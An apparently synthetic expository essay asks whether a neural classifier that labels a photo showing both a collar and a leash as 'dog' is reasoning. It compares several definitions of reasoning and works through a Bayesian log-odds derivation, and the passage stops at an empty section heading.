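# When a neural classifier can be said to reason

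## The question and the collar-and-leash example

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of labels, usually with a probability for each label. It learns how to sort from examples that people have labelled, rather than from rules written by its designers. People disagree about whether anything such a program does counts as reasoning, and an invented example shows what the disagreement is about.

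Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell dogs from other animals. Some of the dog photographs show a collar with the leash out of view, and others show a leash with the collar out of view, perhaps under long fur or beyond the edge of the frame. No training photograph shows both. The network then receives a new photograph that shows both, and it outputs "dog".

One description of this is that the network had two pieces of evidence for a dog and inferred that the animal was one. The rival description is that the network summed two associations it had learned in training, collar with "dog" and leash with "dog". Both descriptions fit the output equally well.

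*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a method that computes a "reasons vector" for each neuron and, from that, how strongly the neuron supports a proposition, such as that an image depicts the digit 2. In these terms, a neuron that responds to collars supplies a reason for "dog". By contrast, the lecture notes for the University of Rochester's *Neural Networks* (2021) claim that "pattern transduction falls short of thinking", where transduction means turning one pattern into another. Neither source settles whether a network reasons. One can compute how strongly a neuron supports a proposition whether or not the network reasons. The lecture notes also object that networks need far more examples than people do, but this concerns how a network learns, not what a trained one does with a photograph. Examining the network's internals may not settle the question either. *Literal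 Perceptual Inference*, a philosophical essay, argues that the structure of the representations involved is not enough, in general, to distinguish inference from association. If that is right, finding two stored associations inside the network would not by itself show that it did not infer.

### From pixels to a label

A neural network receives an image as numbers. In the example in Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?*, an image of 50 by 50 pixels becomes 2,500 numbers. A neuron, the building block of the network, is a mathematical function with several inputs and one output. Each input has a weight, a number that sets how much that input affects the output. The neuron also has a bias, a number that sets its general tendency towards a high or low output. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

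As an image passes through the layers, the details of single pixels give way to "increasingly abstracted descriptions" of the image, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*. The patterns that neurons respond to are called features. A dark band against a lighter area might be a feature in an early layer, and a collar might be a feature in a later one. A feature of the input that makes a label more or less probable is a cue for that label.

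The last step turns features into one score per label. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*, analyse a network small enough for the whole step to fit on a line. It divides the image X into patches, compares every patch with a set of learned filters for label i, and adds up the responses:

F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p ReLU(⟨w_i,r , x_p⟩)

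Here x_p is a patch, w_i,r is one of the filters for label i (a filter is just a list of weights), and the angle brackets measure how well the two match. ReLU, in the smoothed form that Li and colleagues use, turns negative matches into zero and shrinks weak ones, so that noise counts for little. A second formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

probability of label i = exp(F_i(X)) / Σ_j exp(F_j(X))

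If a collar matches one "dog" filter and a leash matches another, each adds to the score for "dog". The summing description is therefore literally true of this small network. It may be incomplete for a deeper network, which can build features out of other features before it adds anything up. A forward pass is one complete run of an input through the layers, from pixels to probabilities.

Training sets the weights. They start at random values. For each training example, that is, an image together with its correct label, the network produces its probabilities, and a loss measures how far off they are: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. This is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as it falls towards zero. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

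new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After very many such steps the network's answers mostly agree with the labels.

The network never brings the two groups of dog photographs together. A collar picture shifts some weights, a leash picture shifts others (or partly the same ones), and only the weights remain when the test photograph arrives. Which features gain weight also depends on what else is in the training set. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) took a network trained on cats and dogs and altered an image step by step to raise its "dog" score, which produced head-shaped patterns. With a network trained on planes and dogs, the same procedure produced whole dogs, with torsos and legs. The paper's tentative explanation, which the second network roughly confirms, is that cats and dogs differ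 mainly in the head, whereas nearly any part of a dog is enough to rule out a plane. Likewise, a collar is a cue for "dog" only as long as few of the cats and sheep in the training set wear one.

### Language models and written steps

A language model is a classifier too. Its input is text, its labels are the tokens of its vocabulary (words or pieces of words), and each forward pass gives every token a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, the model runs a pass, appends a token to the text and runs again on the longer text.

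This lets the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, which the dog classifier cannot do. The practice is called chain of thought. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer, gives the example of a model that has to name the winner of the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model can write that the year was 1989, then that Camilo José Cela won in 1989, and then give his name, or it can give his name at once. When it writes the year down, later passes take it as input and a reader can check it. If the model answers at once, whatever links the singer to the novelist is hidden in the weights and the pass itself, and Evans concedes that researchers often do not know for sure whether the model has combined two facts or memorised the response.

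The amount of computation also differs. A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, however hard the input is. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass therefore cannot in general carry out computations whose depth has to grow with the input. They add that written steps can get around this limit because the model can record a partial result and continue from it. But the written steps may not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. In the collar-and-leash example, the classifier processes the photograph in one pass and writes no steps, so the question of faithfulness does not arise. A finding that some chatbot reasons well in writing would tell us little about what happened in that pass.

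### Right answers, many examples, and reasoning

People arguing about cases like this one can easily confuse three questions: whether the answer is right, whether it draws on several training examples, and whether the process that produced it is reasoning. We can answer yes to any one of them and no to another.

Rightness is the easiest to check and tells us least about the rest. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) examined a classifier that had a label for sunglasses. To a large extent, the paper found, the network had learned to detect a human face wearing sunglasses, and it failed when the glasses were there and the face was not. On a test set full of faces nobody would have noticed. A leash can mislead in the same way: AI Weirdness (2018), a blog post on the mistakes of photo-labelling software, reported that sheep on leashes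 came out as dogs. These are anecdotes about systems of that time, and they give no error rate, but the mistake is just what one would expect from software that leans on the leash. (To lean on surroundings is not a fault in itself. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, show a photograph in which the owners in the background are critical for recognising the dog.)

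Every weight in a network is the product of many training examples, so in a weak sense every answer draws on several of them. A more interesting question is whether the answer required information that no single example contained. The collar-and-leash case is weaker evidence of this than it first appears, because either cue would have been enough. A network that had learned about collars and nothing about leashes would also call the test photograph a dog.

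Such one-sided learning is possible. The nearest published counterpart to the example is a thought experiment in Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. Each of two classes has two features. Of the images, 80% show both features of their class, 10% show only one, and 10% show only the other. The network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly, and those images then have almost no further effect on the weights. The remaining images are too few for the network to learn the other feature, so it memorises them by their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones, and which feature it learns depends on the random starting weights. Allen-Zhu and Li prove results of this kind for a two-layer network. Li and colleagues report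 the same pattern for their three-layer network, which after ordinary training makes no errors on new images that show both features but misclassifies up to half of those that show one.

The invented example differs in that none of its training photographs shows both cues. A network that had learned only collars would still get the whole leash group wrong, and those errors would keep changing its weights, so it probably learns both cues. A correct answer on the test photograph would not show this, because one cue is enough to classify that photograph correctly. To find out, an experimenter has to remove one cue and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, which is easy with some image sets, such as UrbanCars. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes each UrbanCars picture as a composite of a car, a background and a second object, with the type of the second object matching the class of the car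 with probability 0.95. An experimenter can swap the background without changing the car or the object.

Other experiments give stronger evidence that the model combined examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained language models on documents that did not individually reveal the answer. Evans describes one task in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. Each document contained a single pair of numbers x and y from an unnamed rule such as 3x + 1. After training, the model could state the rule when asked, with no examples in the prompt and no written steps. Many rules fit any single pair, so the model must have combined many pairs. In another task, each document reported one toss of a biased coin, and it can take 50 or 100 tosses to tell one degree of bias from another.

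Whether estimating the coin's bias is reasoning depends on the definition, since counting heads also combines a hundred examples. Evans counts probabilistic and inductive inference as reasoning, so the estimate can qualify for him, but someone who requires a series of steps from premises to a conclusion will want more. The interviewer raised a different doubt about the number task, suggesting that training had merely attached a new name to a function already stored in the weights. Evans replied that the models had learned quite a wide range of functions, but he granted that something like this could be part of the explanation. On either account the answer is right and took many examples, so the accounts differ only over the process.

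The same process can also produce both right and wrong answers. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and traced both the sound and the false conclusions that models draw from newly learned facts to a single mechanism, the association of concepts. It yields sound conclusions when the concepts are causally related and false ones when they are not, so a correct conclusion does not by itself make the mechanism reasoning.

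An older experiment shows how quickly people infer a reasoning process from correct answers. *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks* (2019) trained image classifiers to label pictures of two integers with their sum. It withheld the pairs 5+5, 4+6 and 6+4 from the class "10", so no training image of that class contained a 4, a 5 or a 6. The networks labelled the withheld pairs correctly, and the paper credits them with "strong autonomous reasoning abilities", in contrast to a classifier that arrives at "dog" from features such as legs and a head. The result is evidence against the networks merely associating the shapes of numerals with sums. But a network could pass this test by assigning each numeral a quantity and adding the two, and the sceptic thinks the dog classifier also adds learned quantities.

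### What hangs on the word

Calling the process reasoning matters because it leads most people to expect correct answers in new situations, such as a photograph of a collar and a leash on a hook in an empty hallway. A person who can reason about dogs concludes that a dog probably lives there but is not in the photograph. A network that adds the collar's association with dogs to the leash's may well output "dog", and with more confidence than it would have had from the leash alone.

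People make that prediction too readily. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) discusses the human tendency to see cognition everywhere and a strict rule that some scientists recommend to counter it. Under this rule, behaviour is evidence of a cognitive capability only if some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference.

People can also underestimate what models can do. Treutlein and colleagues started from the worry that developers might delete a dangerous fact from the training data and a model might still piece it together from hints scattered over many documents. Before the results were in, Evans informally asked AI safety researchers whether models could combine information in the way the experiments required. The researchers answered no for most of the results that he and his colleagues later obtained.

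## What "reasoning" has been taken to require

### Deriving "dog" from rules

A program could label the photograph without having learned anything from examples. Suppose it receives two general rules and two facts about *a*, the animal in the picture:

1. For every x, if x wears a collar, then x is a dog.
2. For every x, if x is on a leash, then x is a dog.
3. *a* wears a collar.
4. *a* is on a leash.

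The program substitutes *a* for x in the first rule, which gives "if *a* wears a collar, then *a* is a dog". From this and the third line it derives "*a* is a dog" by modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". This is symbolic inference, which derives a conclusion from explicitly represented premises using rules that depend on the premises' form. *RuleReasoner* (Liu, Li and Zheng, 2026) presents the textbook case in the same way, with "Socrates is a man" as a given fact, "all men are mortal" as a given rule and "Socrates is mortal" as the derived fact.

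Each premise is a separate line that a person can read, correct or delete. Modus ponens depends only on form, so the same step would take the program from "has fronds" to "is a fern". The variable x lets one rule cover every animal, including those the rule's writer never considered. The step is also valid in the logical sense, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The program can then use the conclusion as a premise. Given the further rule that dogs are mammals, it derives that *a* is a mammal.

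A valid argument can have false premises. Cats wear collars too, so the first rule is false, and the program will validly derive that a collared cat is a dog. Logicians call an argument sound only if it is valid and its premises are true.

The program carries out modus ponens, but the rule is not written among the four lines. *The Best Game in Town* (by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum), which defends the idea that thought has a language-like format, similarly describes the rules of human logical inference as procedures built into the architecture of the mind. So we can't rule out that a neural network reasons just because nobody can find all its rules written down inside it. The symbolic program and the network differ in how they hold "if collar, then dog". The program stores it as a premise that other steps can also use, for example to conclude from "*a* is not a dog" that *a* wears no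 collar. In the network, the corresponding item is a weight whose only use is to raise the "dog" score when a collar is present.

In the derivation above, lines 2 and 4 did no work. Delete them and the conclusion still follows. Using them gives a second proof of something the program had already proved. The same holds in terms of probability: if the collar rule has no exceptions, the probability of a dog given a collar is 1, and the leash cannot raise it. The leash can help only if the rules have exceptions. Suppose that 70 of every 100 collared animals are dogs, and that 40 of the 100 are also on a leash, of which 38 are dogs. A collar alone then makes a dog 70% probable, and a collar with a leash makes it 95% probable. This gain belongs to probabilistic inference, so deduction from the two rules is the wrong standard for judging how well a network combines the cues. (A strict rule could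 require both cues at once, but then neither would count for anything alone.)

Nonmonotonic logic, which *Position* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2025) includes among its examples of reasoning, handles exceptions by letting a program withdraw a conclusion when it receives new information. For example, a program might infer from a leash that an animal is a dog, then withdraw that conclusion when a bleat indicates a sheep. However, a rule of this kind does not specify how much a second cue should increase the program's confidence.

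*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of inference by their direction. Deduction goes from a fact and a rule to a new fact, induction goes from facts to a rule, and abduction goes from a rule and an observed fact to another fact that would explain it. People who conclude "dog" from a collar probably believe that dogs often wear collars, not that whatever wears a collar is a dog. A dog would explain the collar, so their inference is closer to abduction than to deduction. Training a classifier resembles induction, since it turns many labelled cases into something general. Someone who counts induction as reasoning might therefore find more reasoning in the training than in the forward pass.

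### Recombining what one already knows

Most authors define reasoning more broadly than deduction, since doctors and weather forecasters would otherwise seldom count as reasoning. But a definition can easily be too broad. The survey *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) defines reasoning as the process of drawing conclusions from available information. By that definition, a thermostat reasons if switching on the heating in response to the room's temperature counts as drawing a conclusion. The thesis *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) takes up a stricter proposal, which it connects with a 1990 critique by Walton. In this proposal, an inference uses a rule to connect propositions, and reasoning leads from premises to conclusions through such a rule. The thesis goes on to define reasoning in deep networks as a directional process of this kind. A thermostat follows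 a rule but seems to have no propositions. It is much less clear whether the activation of a neuron is a proposition.

*The Parameters of Educability* (2024) holds that no known definition characterises human reasoning well. It proposes a general mechanism for chaining steps that can support many kinds of reasoning, such as predicting what people will do by attributing motives to them.

In *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (2011), Léon Bottou suggested that a plausible definition of reasoning is "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". "Algebraically" means that there are rules for combining pieces. The pieces are formulas in logic and conditional probabilities in probability theory. In Bottou's examples, they are trained modules, such as the parts of a face recogniser.

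Photographs labelled with a person's name are scarce, but pairs of faces are easy to collect, along with a good guess as to whether they show the same person. Two faces in one picture probably belong to different people, and two faces in successive frames of a video probably belong to the same person. An engineer can use these pairs to train a preprocessor, which turns a face into a short list of numbers, and a comparator, which compares two such lists. The engineer can then connect the preprocessor to a new classifier and train the classifier to name people from the few labelled photographs. What the preprocessor learned from comparing faces helps the classifier name them.

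The engineer joins the modules. Bottou uses the term "reasoning system" for a space of models together with the rules for composing them, so a module can belong to a reasoning system without itself reasoning. In the dog example, a collar detector and a leash detector that were trained separately and then joined by a rule would qualify as such a system. In the classifier as described, nobody composes anything after training.

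In Bottou's examples, a new question is a new task, such as reading a whole page with modules trained to separate and recognise characters. Counting every new photograph as a new question seems too broad, because every trained classifier would then count as reasoning. So would a linear filter, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, provided the weights were learned from data. The dog classifier does not meet the new-task condition, since it performs the task it was trained on. A probabilistic model of animals, collars and leashes could meet it, because the same stored probabilities would also yield an answer to a different question, such as how likely a collared dog is to be on a leash.

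Bottou counts even astrology as a reasoning system, though one with questionable predictive powers. He also rejects equating reasoning with logic. People look at a scene and know what is in it, and he sees no evidence that they analyse it formally first. He suggests that this is "already a form of reasoning, but not yet formal or logical", because people can afterwards give logical arguments for what they saw. That ability is weak support, since people can also give arguments for conclusions they reached in some other way. The dog classifier, in any case, gives no arguments afterwards.

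Bottou treats questions about interventions as a further kind of reasoning, causal reasoning, which needs more than correlations. Open umbrellas are a good sign of rain, for example, but banning umbrellas will not stop the rain. Likewise, a system may have learned to use leashes as a cue for dogs but have no means of working out what happens when someone puts a leash on a sheep.

### Searching for a connection

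Nwadike and colleagues set a much higher bar. For them, reasoning is a search for a connection between the concepts in the input and those in the output, through a chain of intermediate concepts. They formalise it as a sequence of states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, s_k = f_k(s_{k−1}), stopping at the first k for which H(x, s_k) = 1

Here x is the input, each f is a step that turns one state into the next, and H tests whether the goal has been reached. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop must depend on the state so far, so a network does not meet the requirement just by having a hundred layers. The idea goes back to John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that the mind sees some agreements between ideas immediately, and who kept the word "reasoning" for cases in which it has to search for other ideas in between.

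Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from two other ways of getting an answer right, memorization and comprehension. Memorization is the near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen, and it tends to fail when the wording changes much. Comprehension relies on learned associations and still works when the text is paraphrased. Their example is a multiple-choice question about Sammy, who wants to go where the people are. A model can answer it just by associating "people" with "populated areas". The definitions concern text, but the dog classifier's association of collars and leashes with "dog" would clearly count as comprehension.

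Nwadike and colleagues illustrate reasoning with a question about a study of a special education programme for children aged three to five. The programme improved the children's chances at school, and the argument concludes that a similar one would help all children. The task is to find the flaw, and the correct option is that the study's researchers unknowingly included many children who had already had some other schooling. Nwadike and colleagues claim that memory and association cannot find this answer. That seems too strong for a model trained on thousands of arguments with the same flaw. They themselves observe that a model that has seen three mathematics questions of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth, whereas one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next by completing a pattern. Whether a question requires reasoning can therefore depend on the system's training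 data.

This definition is too narrow to be a general one. It excludes the derivation at the start of this section, which took a fixed number of steps and involved no search, though it would be odd to deny that it was reasoning. It also excludes a network that always goes from leash to collar to dog in two steps. Evans allows for out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion through steps that appear in neither its input nor its written output, and he does not require the number of steps to vary.

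Lawrence and Maasch reject the idea that reasoning is the same as search, drawing on the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Simon considered a program that starts from axioms and keeps adding whatever follows from them until it reaches the target theorem. This can be described as search, because the program is looking for a path to the theorem, and equally as reasoning, because each new line follows from earlier ones. Simon associated search with discovery and reasoning with proof. Opinion in the field is divided. In a survey they cite by an association of AI researchers, 44.7% of respondents agreed that reasoning involves a search process.

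The definition is also too wide. Nwadike and colleagues give looking up a file as an example of their abstract scheme. A program that opens one folder after another until it finds the file chooses its steps and stops in the right way, but few people would say that it reasons. A thermostat that heats until the room reaches 20 degrees at least stops in the right way. One could reply that neither device connects concepts, but then the word "concept" excludes them, and the formula for search does not help.

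### Applying rules exactly

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *What is AI reasoning?*, proposed a definition that is meant to fit symbolic programs and neural networks alike. Reasoning, for them, is the selection and application of rules that act on prior beliefs and current evidence and produce updated beliefs. At step t the system is in a state made up of its beliefs B_t, its evidence E_t and its rules R_t. A step of reasoning applies some rule r from the rule set:

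B_t = r(B_{t−1}, E_t)

In deduction, all the evidence is given at the start as premises, and the rules stay fixed. In Bayesian inference, B is a probability and r is Bayes' rule, which updates that probability when new data arrive. A second kind of rule can change the rules themselves. A step is valid if it applies a rule in the set exactly, even if the rule is a bad one. The system may even pick its rules at random.

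The dog classifier meets this definition, which requires only one step and allows the rules to be learned. The rules can include decision boundaries, which separate the inputs that a classifier labels "dog" from the rest. If B₀ is the initial leaning towards "dog", E₁ is the collar and the leash, and r is "add the weights and compare the sum with zero", then the classifier reasons validly in one step.

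A thermostat also meets the definition, if its reading of the room counts as a belief. Lawrence and Maasch accept such consequences. They concede that a program that answers "4" to every query "vacuously" meets the standard, and one of their worked examples is a language model that predicts each word from counts of word pairs. They add that fitting the definition is not necessarily meaningful. Their checklist for researchers has a stricter item, a "useful, nontrivial reasoning process beyond standard ML inference", but this is advice on what is worth reporting, not part of the definition. The classifier's forward pass is standard machine-learning inference, so it would presumably fail that item.

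Lawrence and Maasch want the requirement of exactness to exclude what they call reasoning zombies, systems that superficially behave like reasoners but lack valid internal mechanisms. It is hard to see how the requirement can do this alone, because every network computes exactly the function that its weights define and can fall short only of a rule that somebody has specified beforehand. For example, a network that adds cues may follow the rule "add the weights" exactly but follow "whatever wears a collar is a dog" only roughly, making errors when fur hides half the collar. Whether it reasons validly or counts as a zombie depends on which rule it is judged by. Lawrence and Maasch do make the researcher responsible for naming the rules, and without that step the definition cannot determine whether a particular network reasons.

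Philosophers usually also require a mind. Lawrence and Maasch quote John Broome, for whom reasoning is a mental process of operating on the contents of one's attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, by following a rule. Some philosophers add the taking condition, that a reasoner draws its conclusion because it takes the premises to support it. These requirements exclude thermostats but risk being too strict. Henry Richardson's entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which Lawrence and Maasch also quote, describes reasoning as "active or explicit thinking" guided by the reasoner's assessment of her reasons. A vet who sees at a glance that an animal is a dog does no such thinking, and most everyday judgement doesn't involve it either.

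### A checklist for symbol-like processing

One can also ask how closely a system's internal states resemble the lines of the derivation. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list six core properties of a language of thought, a system of mental representation that resembles a formal language:

1. Discrete constituents. In "that is a pink square object" one can delete "square" and leave the rest intact. A network that gives the collar and the leash separate inputs has something of this kind.
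2. Role-filler independence. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same roles and the same people, differently assigned. A classifier that only adds cues has no roles, so it cannot represent who is on the leash and who is holding it.
3. Predicate-argument structure. "John smokes" applies a predicate to an individual. A single neuron could stand for the whole thought that John smokes, but no part of the neuron would stand for John.
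4. Logical operators. Symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" keep their identity wherever they occur. Such a symbol lets a system pass from "A or B" and "not A" to B, whatever A and B are.
5. Inferential promiscuity. The system can use its representations for inference automatically and without the help of natural language. A "dog" label that the network only outputs takes part in no further inference.
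6. Abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general with no particular shape or colour. A "dog" score that responds to poodles and mastiffs alike arguably comes close.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that many, perhaps all, of these properties are not strictly necessary for a language of thought. They treat the properties as somewhat independent scales on which a format can be more or less language-like, but expect them to occur together. Finding two of them in a system should therefore raise one's confidence that it has others.

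The list would be too narrow as a definition of reasoning. People can solve a puzzle by imagining an object rotating, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that at least some of the representations involved are more like pictures than sentences. The list does not exclude quick judgements, because a symbol-like process need not be slow or conscious. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for language-like structure in perception, in infants and animals, and in automatic thinking. The list can indicate how symbol-like a network's processing is, but not whether reasoning has to be symbol-like.

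### Doubts about the word itself

Some researchers would rather drop the term. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) reviews definitions from research on language models and finds that most describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. He argues that language models do not do this. He treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns to every context a probability distribution over the next token. Training fits this function to the frequencies in a body of text, and nothing in the training objective enforces logic. Højer attributes logical-looking output to regularities in the data that approximate logic.

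He proposes two measures of how good the approximation is. The first concerns any change t to the input that preserves its logic, such as a harmless rewording:

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

The second concerns any conclusion y that follows from x by a rule r, such as modus ponens:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the more closely the model's behaviour matches the logic. Both measures also apply to the dog classifier. Moving the leashed animal from the left of the picture to the right should hardly change the probabilities, and if "collar implies dog" were a strict rule, every picture of a collared animal should receive a probability near 1 for "dog". But a classifier that gives "dog" a probability of 1 for every image gets a perfect score on both measures. Højer does not present them as proof of reasoning, and says they would show only that the kernel is stable.

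Højer's negative argument is less convincing. Calling a system a Markov kernel only describes its inputs and outputs. A program that read the four lines at the start of this section, carried out the derivation and put all its probability on "dog" would also be a Markov kernel. A network may also have learned a rule that the training objective does not enforce, because the rule helped to predict the data. *Logical Information Cells I* (2021) claims, based on experiments, that simple networks trained to classify develop a coherent way of reasoning, in which they break the decision into elementary steps and recombine them. The objection also cannot apply to all neural networks, since some are built for logic. In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) claim that one such kind, sphere neural networks, achieves symbolic-level syllogistic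 reasoning without training data. Højer reports no experiments but plans some with small models and artificial data.

He recommends saying "inference", which he says has fewer psychological connotations. In statistics the word means passing from a sample to a generalisation, and in machine learning it usually means prediction. The change may help engineers, but it would not settle the dispute among philosophers, who disagree just as much about how inference differs from association.

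In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized his field's habit of using "wishful mnemonics", or naming procedures after what they are supposed to do one day. A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND misleads other people and above all himself. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding.

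Following this advice, we would call the dog classifier's last step G0034 and describe what it does. G0034 multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Anyone who wants to call this reasoning has to argue for it from that description. The advice also applies to sceptics, because "pattern matching" and "mere association" are names too, and calling G0034 a pattern matcher does not show that it fails to reason.

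### The definitions applied to two added cues

In its simplest form, the classifier that only adds its two cues computes

score = b + w_c · collar + w_l · leash

where collar and leash are 1 if present and 0 if absent, w_c and w_l are their learned weights, and b is the starting value. It outputs "dog" if the score is above zero. The table applies each standard to this classifier, with Højer's two measures standing in for a definition of his own.

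| Standard | Does the two-cue adder meet it? | What would have to be added | Too wide or too narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic inference | No. Its weights are not premises that other steps can use. | Explicit premises, variables and a conclusion that further steps can use | Too narrow: excludes most human judgement, including the weighing of uncertain evidence |
| Bottou: manipulating acquired knowledge to answer a new question | Only if a new photograph counts as a new question | A way of recombining what it learned to perform a new task | Too wide on the generous reading, which admits any trained linear filter |
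| Nwadike and colleagues: search | No. It always performs the same sum. | Steps and a stopping point that depend on intermediate states | Too narrow for one-step deductions, yet wide enough for a program that looks up files |
| Lawrence and Maasch: exact application of rules | Yes, in one step, if the rule is the weighted sum | Nothing, unless the researcher names a different rule | Too wide: admits a thermostat and a program that always answers "4" |
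| Højer: invariance measures | Possibly, depending on the pictures and the rule | A logical and systematic process behind the outputs, to satisfy the definitions he reviews | Too wide if used alone: a classifier that always answers "dog" passes |
| Quilty-Dunn and colleagues: language-of-thought checklist | In small part. The cues are separate, but there are no roles, predicates or logical operators. | Structured representations that many inferences can use | Too narrow as a definition of reasoning: excludes thinking in images |

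## Adding up evidence from separate cues

Under one condition, a classifier that only adds up its cues reaches exactly the same answer as someone who sees a collar and a leash and uses probability theory to work out how probable a dog is. The derivation of this result also shows when the sum will be wrong.

### Bayes' theorem as a sum

In a made-up collection of photographs, 20% of the subjects are dogs. Of the dogs, 60% have a collar and 40% have a leash. Of the other subjects, 10% have a collar and 5% have a leash. A photograph may not show the neck or the place where a leash would be. We assume this happens as often with dogs as with other subjects, so a cue that is out of view is not evidence either way.

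Write D for "the subject is a dog", ¬D for "it is not", and C for "there is a collar". P(D | C) is the probability of a dog given a collar. Bayes' theorem relates it to quantities we already have:

P(D | C) = P(C | D) · P(D) / P(C)

The same formula holds for ¬D, with the same P(C) at the bottom. Dividing one by the other removes P(C):

P(D | C) / P(¬D | C) = [P(D) / P(¬D)] × [P(C | D) / P(C | ¬D)]

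The left side of the equation is the odds that the subject is a dog, given the collar. On the right side, the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6, because collars are six times as common on dogs as on other subjects. Multiplying them gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.60. A leash has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.05 = 8, so a leash alone gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67.

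For a photograph that shows both a collar and a leash, we need to know how many dogs have both, which the percentages above do not include. They are enough only if the cues are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the label, seeing one cue does not change the probability of the other. In that case, 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of dogs and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of other subjects have both. Out of 1,000 photographs with everything in view, 48 show a dog with both and 4 show something else with both, so the probability of a dog is 48/52, or 0.92.

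Conditionally independent cues can still be correlated across the whole collection. Here 5.2% of all subjects have both a collar and a leash, more than twice the 2.4% expected if the two were unrelated. They are correlated because both are common on dogs. Conditional independence requires only that nothing apart from the label links them.

Logarithms turn the product of odds and ratios into a sum. The log-odds of a label are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence, so log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 0.5. For the photograph with both cues,

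log-odds of a dog = ln 0.25 + ln 6 + ln 8 = −1.39 + 1.79 + 2.08 = 2.48

The leash always adds 2.08 on this scale, but its effect on the probability varies. It raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.67 when it is the only cue, and from 0.60 to 0.92 when there is already a collar.

### One unit and three kinds of photograph

A single artificial neuron can carry out this calculation. It takes the two-cue adder's score, z = b + w_c · collar + w_l · leash, and passes it through the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds back into a probability:

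probability of a dog = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With b = −1.39, w_c = 1.79 and w_l = 2.08, the unit outputs 0.60 for a collar, 0.67 for a leash and 0.92 for both. Statisticians call this formula logistic regression. Dawson and Gupta (2017), in *Probability matching in perceptrons*, trained a hundred such units by gradient descent and compared their weights with the coefficients that a statistics program computed from the same data. The two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is perfect).

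Under Lawrence and Maasch's definition, this is reasoning. Most people would also call it reasoning if a vet worked out the same 0.92 with pencil and paper. Both calculations assume that the cues are conditionally independent. The vet can give up that assumption when someone reminds her that leashes clip to collars, but the unit makes it by adding the two terms, and no photograph can change that.

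Nor did the unit learn the assumption from its training photographs. In the collar-and-leash example these are of three kinds, and the loss is smallest when the unit's output for each kind equals the share of dogs among photographs of that kind. That gives three equations for three unknowns:

| The photograph shows | Share of dogs | Log-odds | What this settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 0.20 | −1.39 | b = −1.39 |
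| A collar only | 0.60 | 0.41 | w_c = 1.79 |
| A leash only | 0.67 | 0.69 | w_l = 2.08 |
| Both | No such training photograph | 2.48, by addition | Nothing |

Once the unit fits the three kinds of photograph in its training set, its parameters are fixed, and the form of the sum determines its output when both cues are present. That output is an extrapolation, because no training photograph has both cues. The training set would be the same whether all subjects with both a collar and a leash were dogs or none were.

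The unit could have a fourth parameter, a weight that applies only when both cues are present. Training would never change this weight, because the slope of the loss with respect to it contains the factor collar × leash, which is zero in every training photograph. If the weight started at zero, the unit would still add the evidence from the two cues.

A collar and a leash together would still give 0.92 if the unit treated a missing cue as evidence. If every neck and every leash were in view, a bare neck would be evidence that the subject is not a dog, because 40% of dogs have no collar, compared with 90% of other subjects. The unit would then learn b = −2.66, w_c = 2.60 and w_l = 2.54. With these values, a collar alone would give 0.49, a leash alone 0.47, and both together 0.92.

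### When one cue brings the other with it

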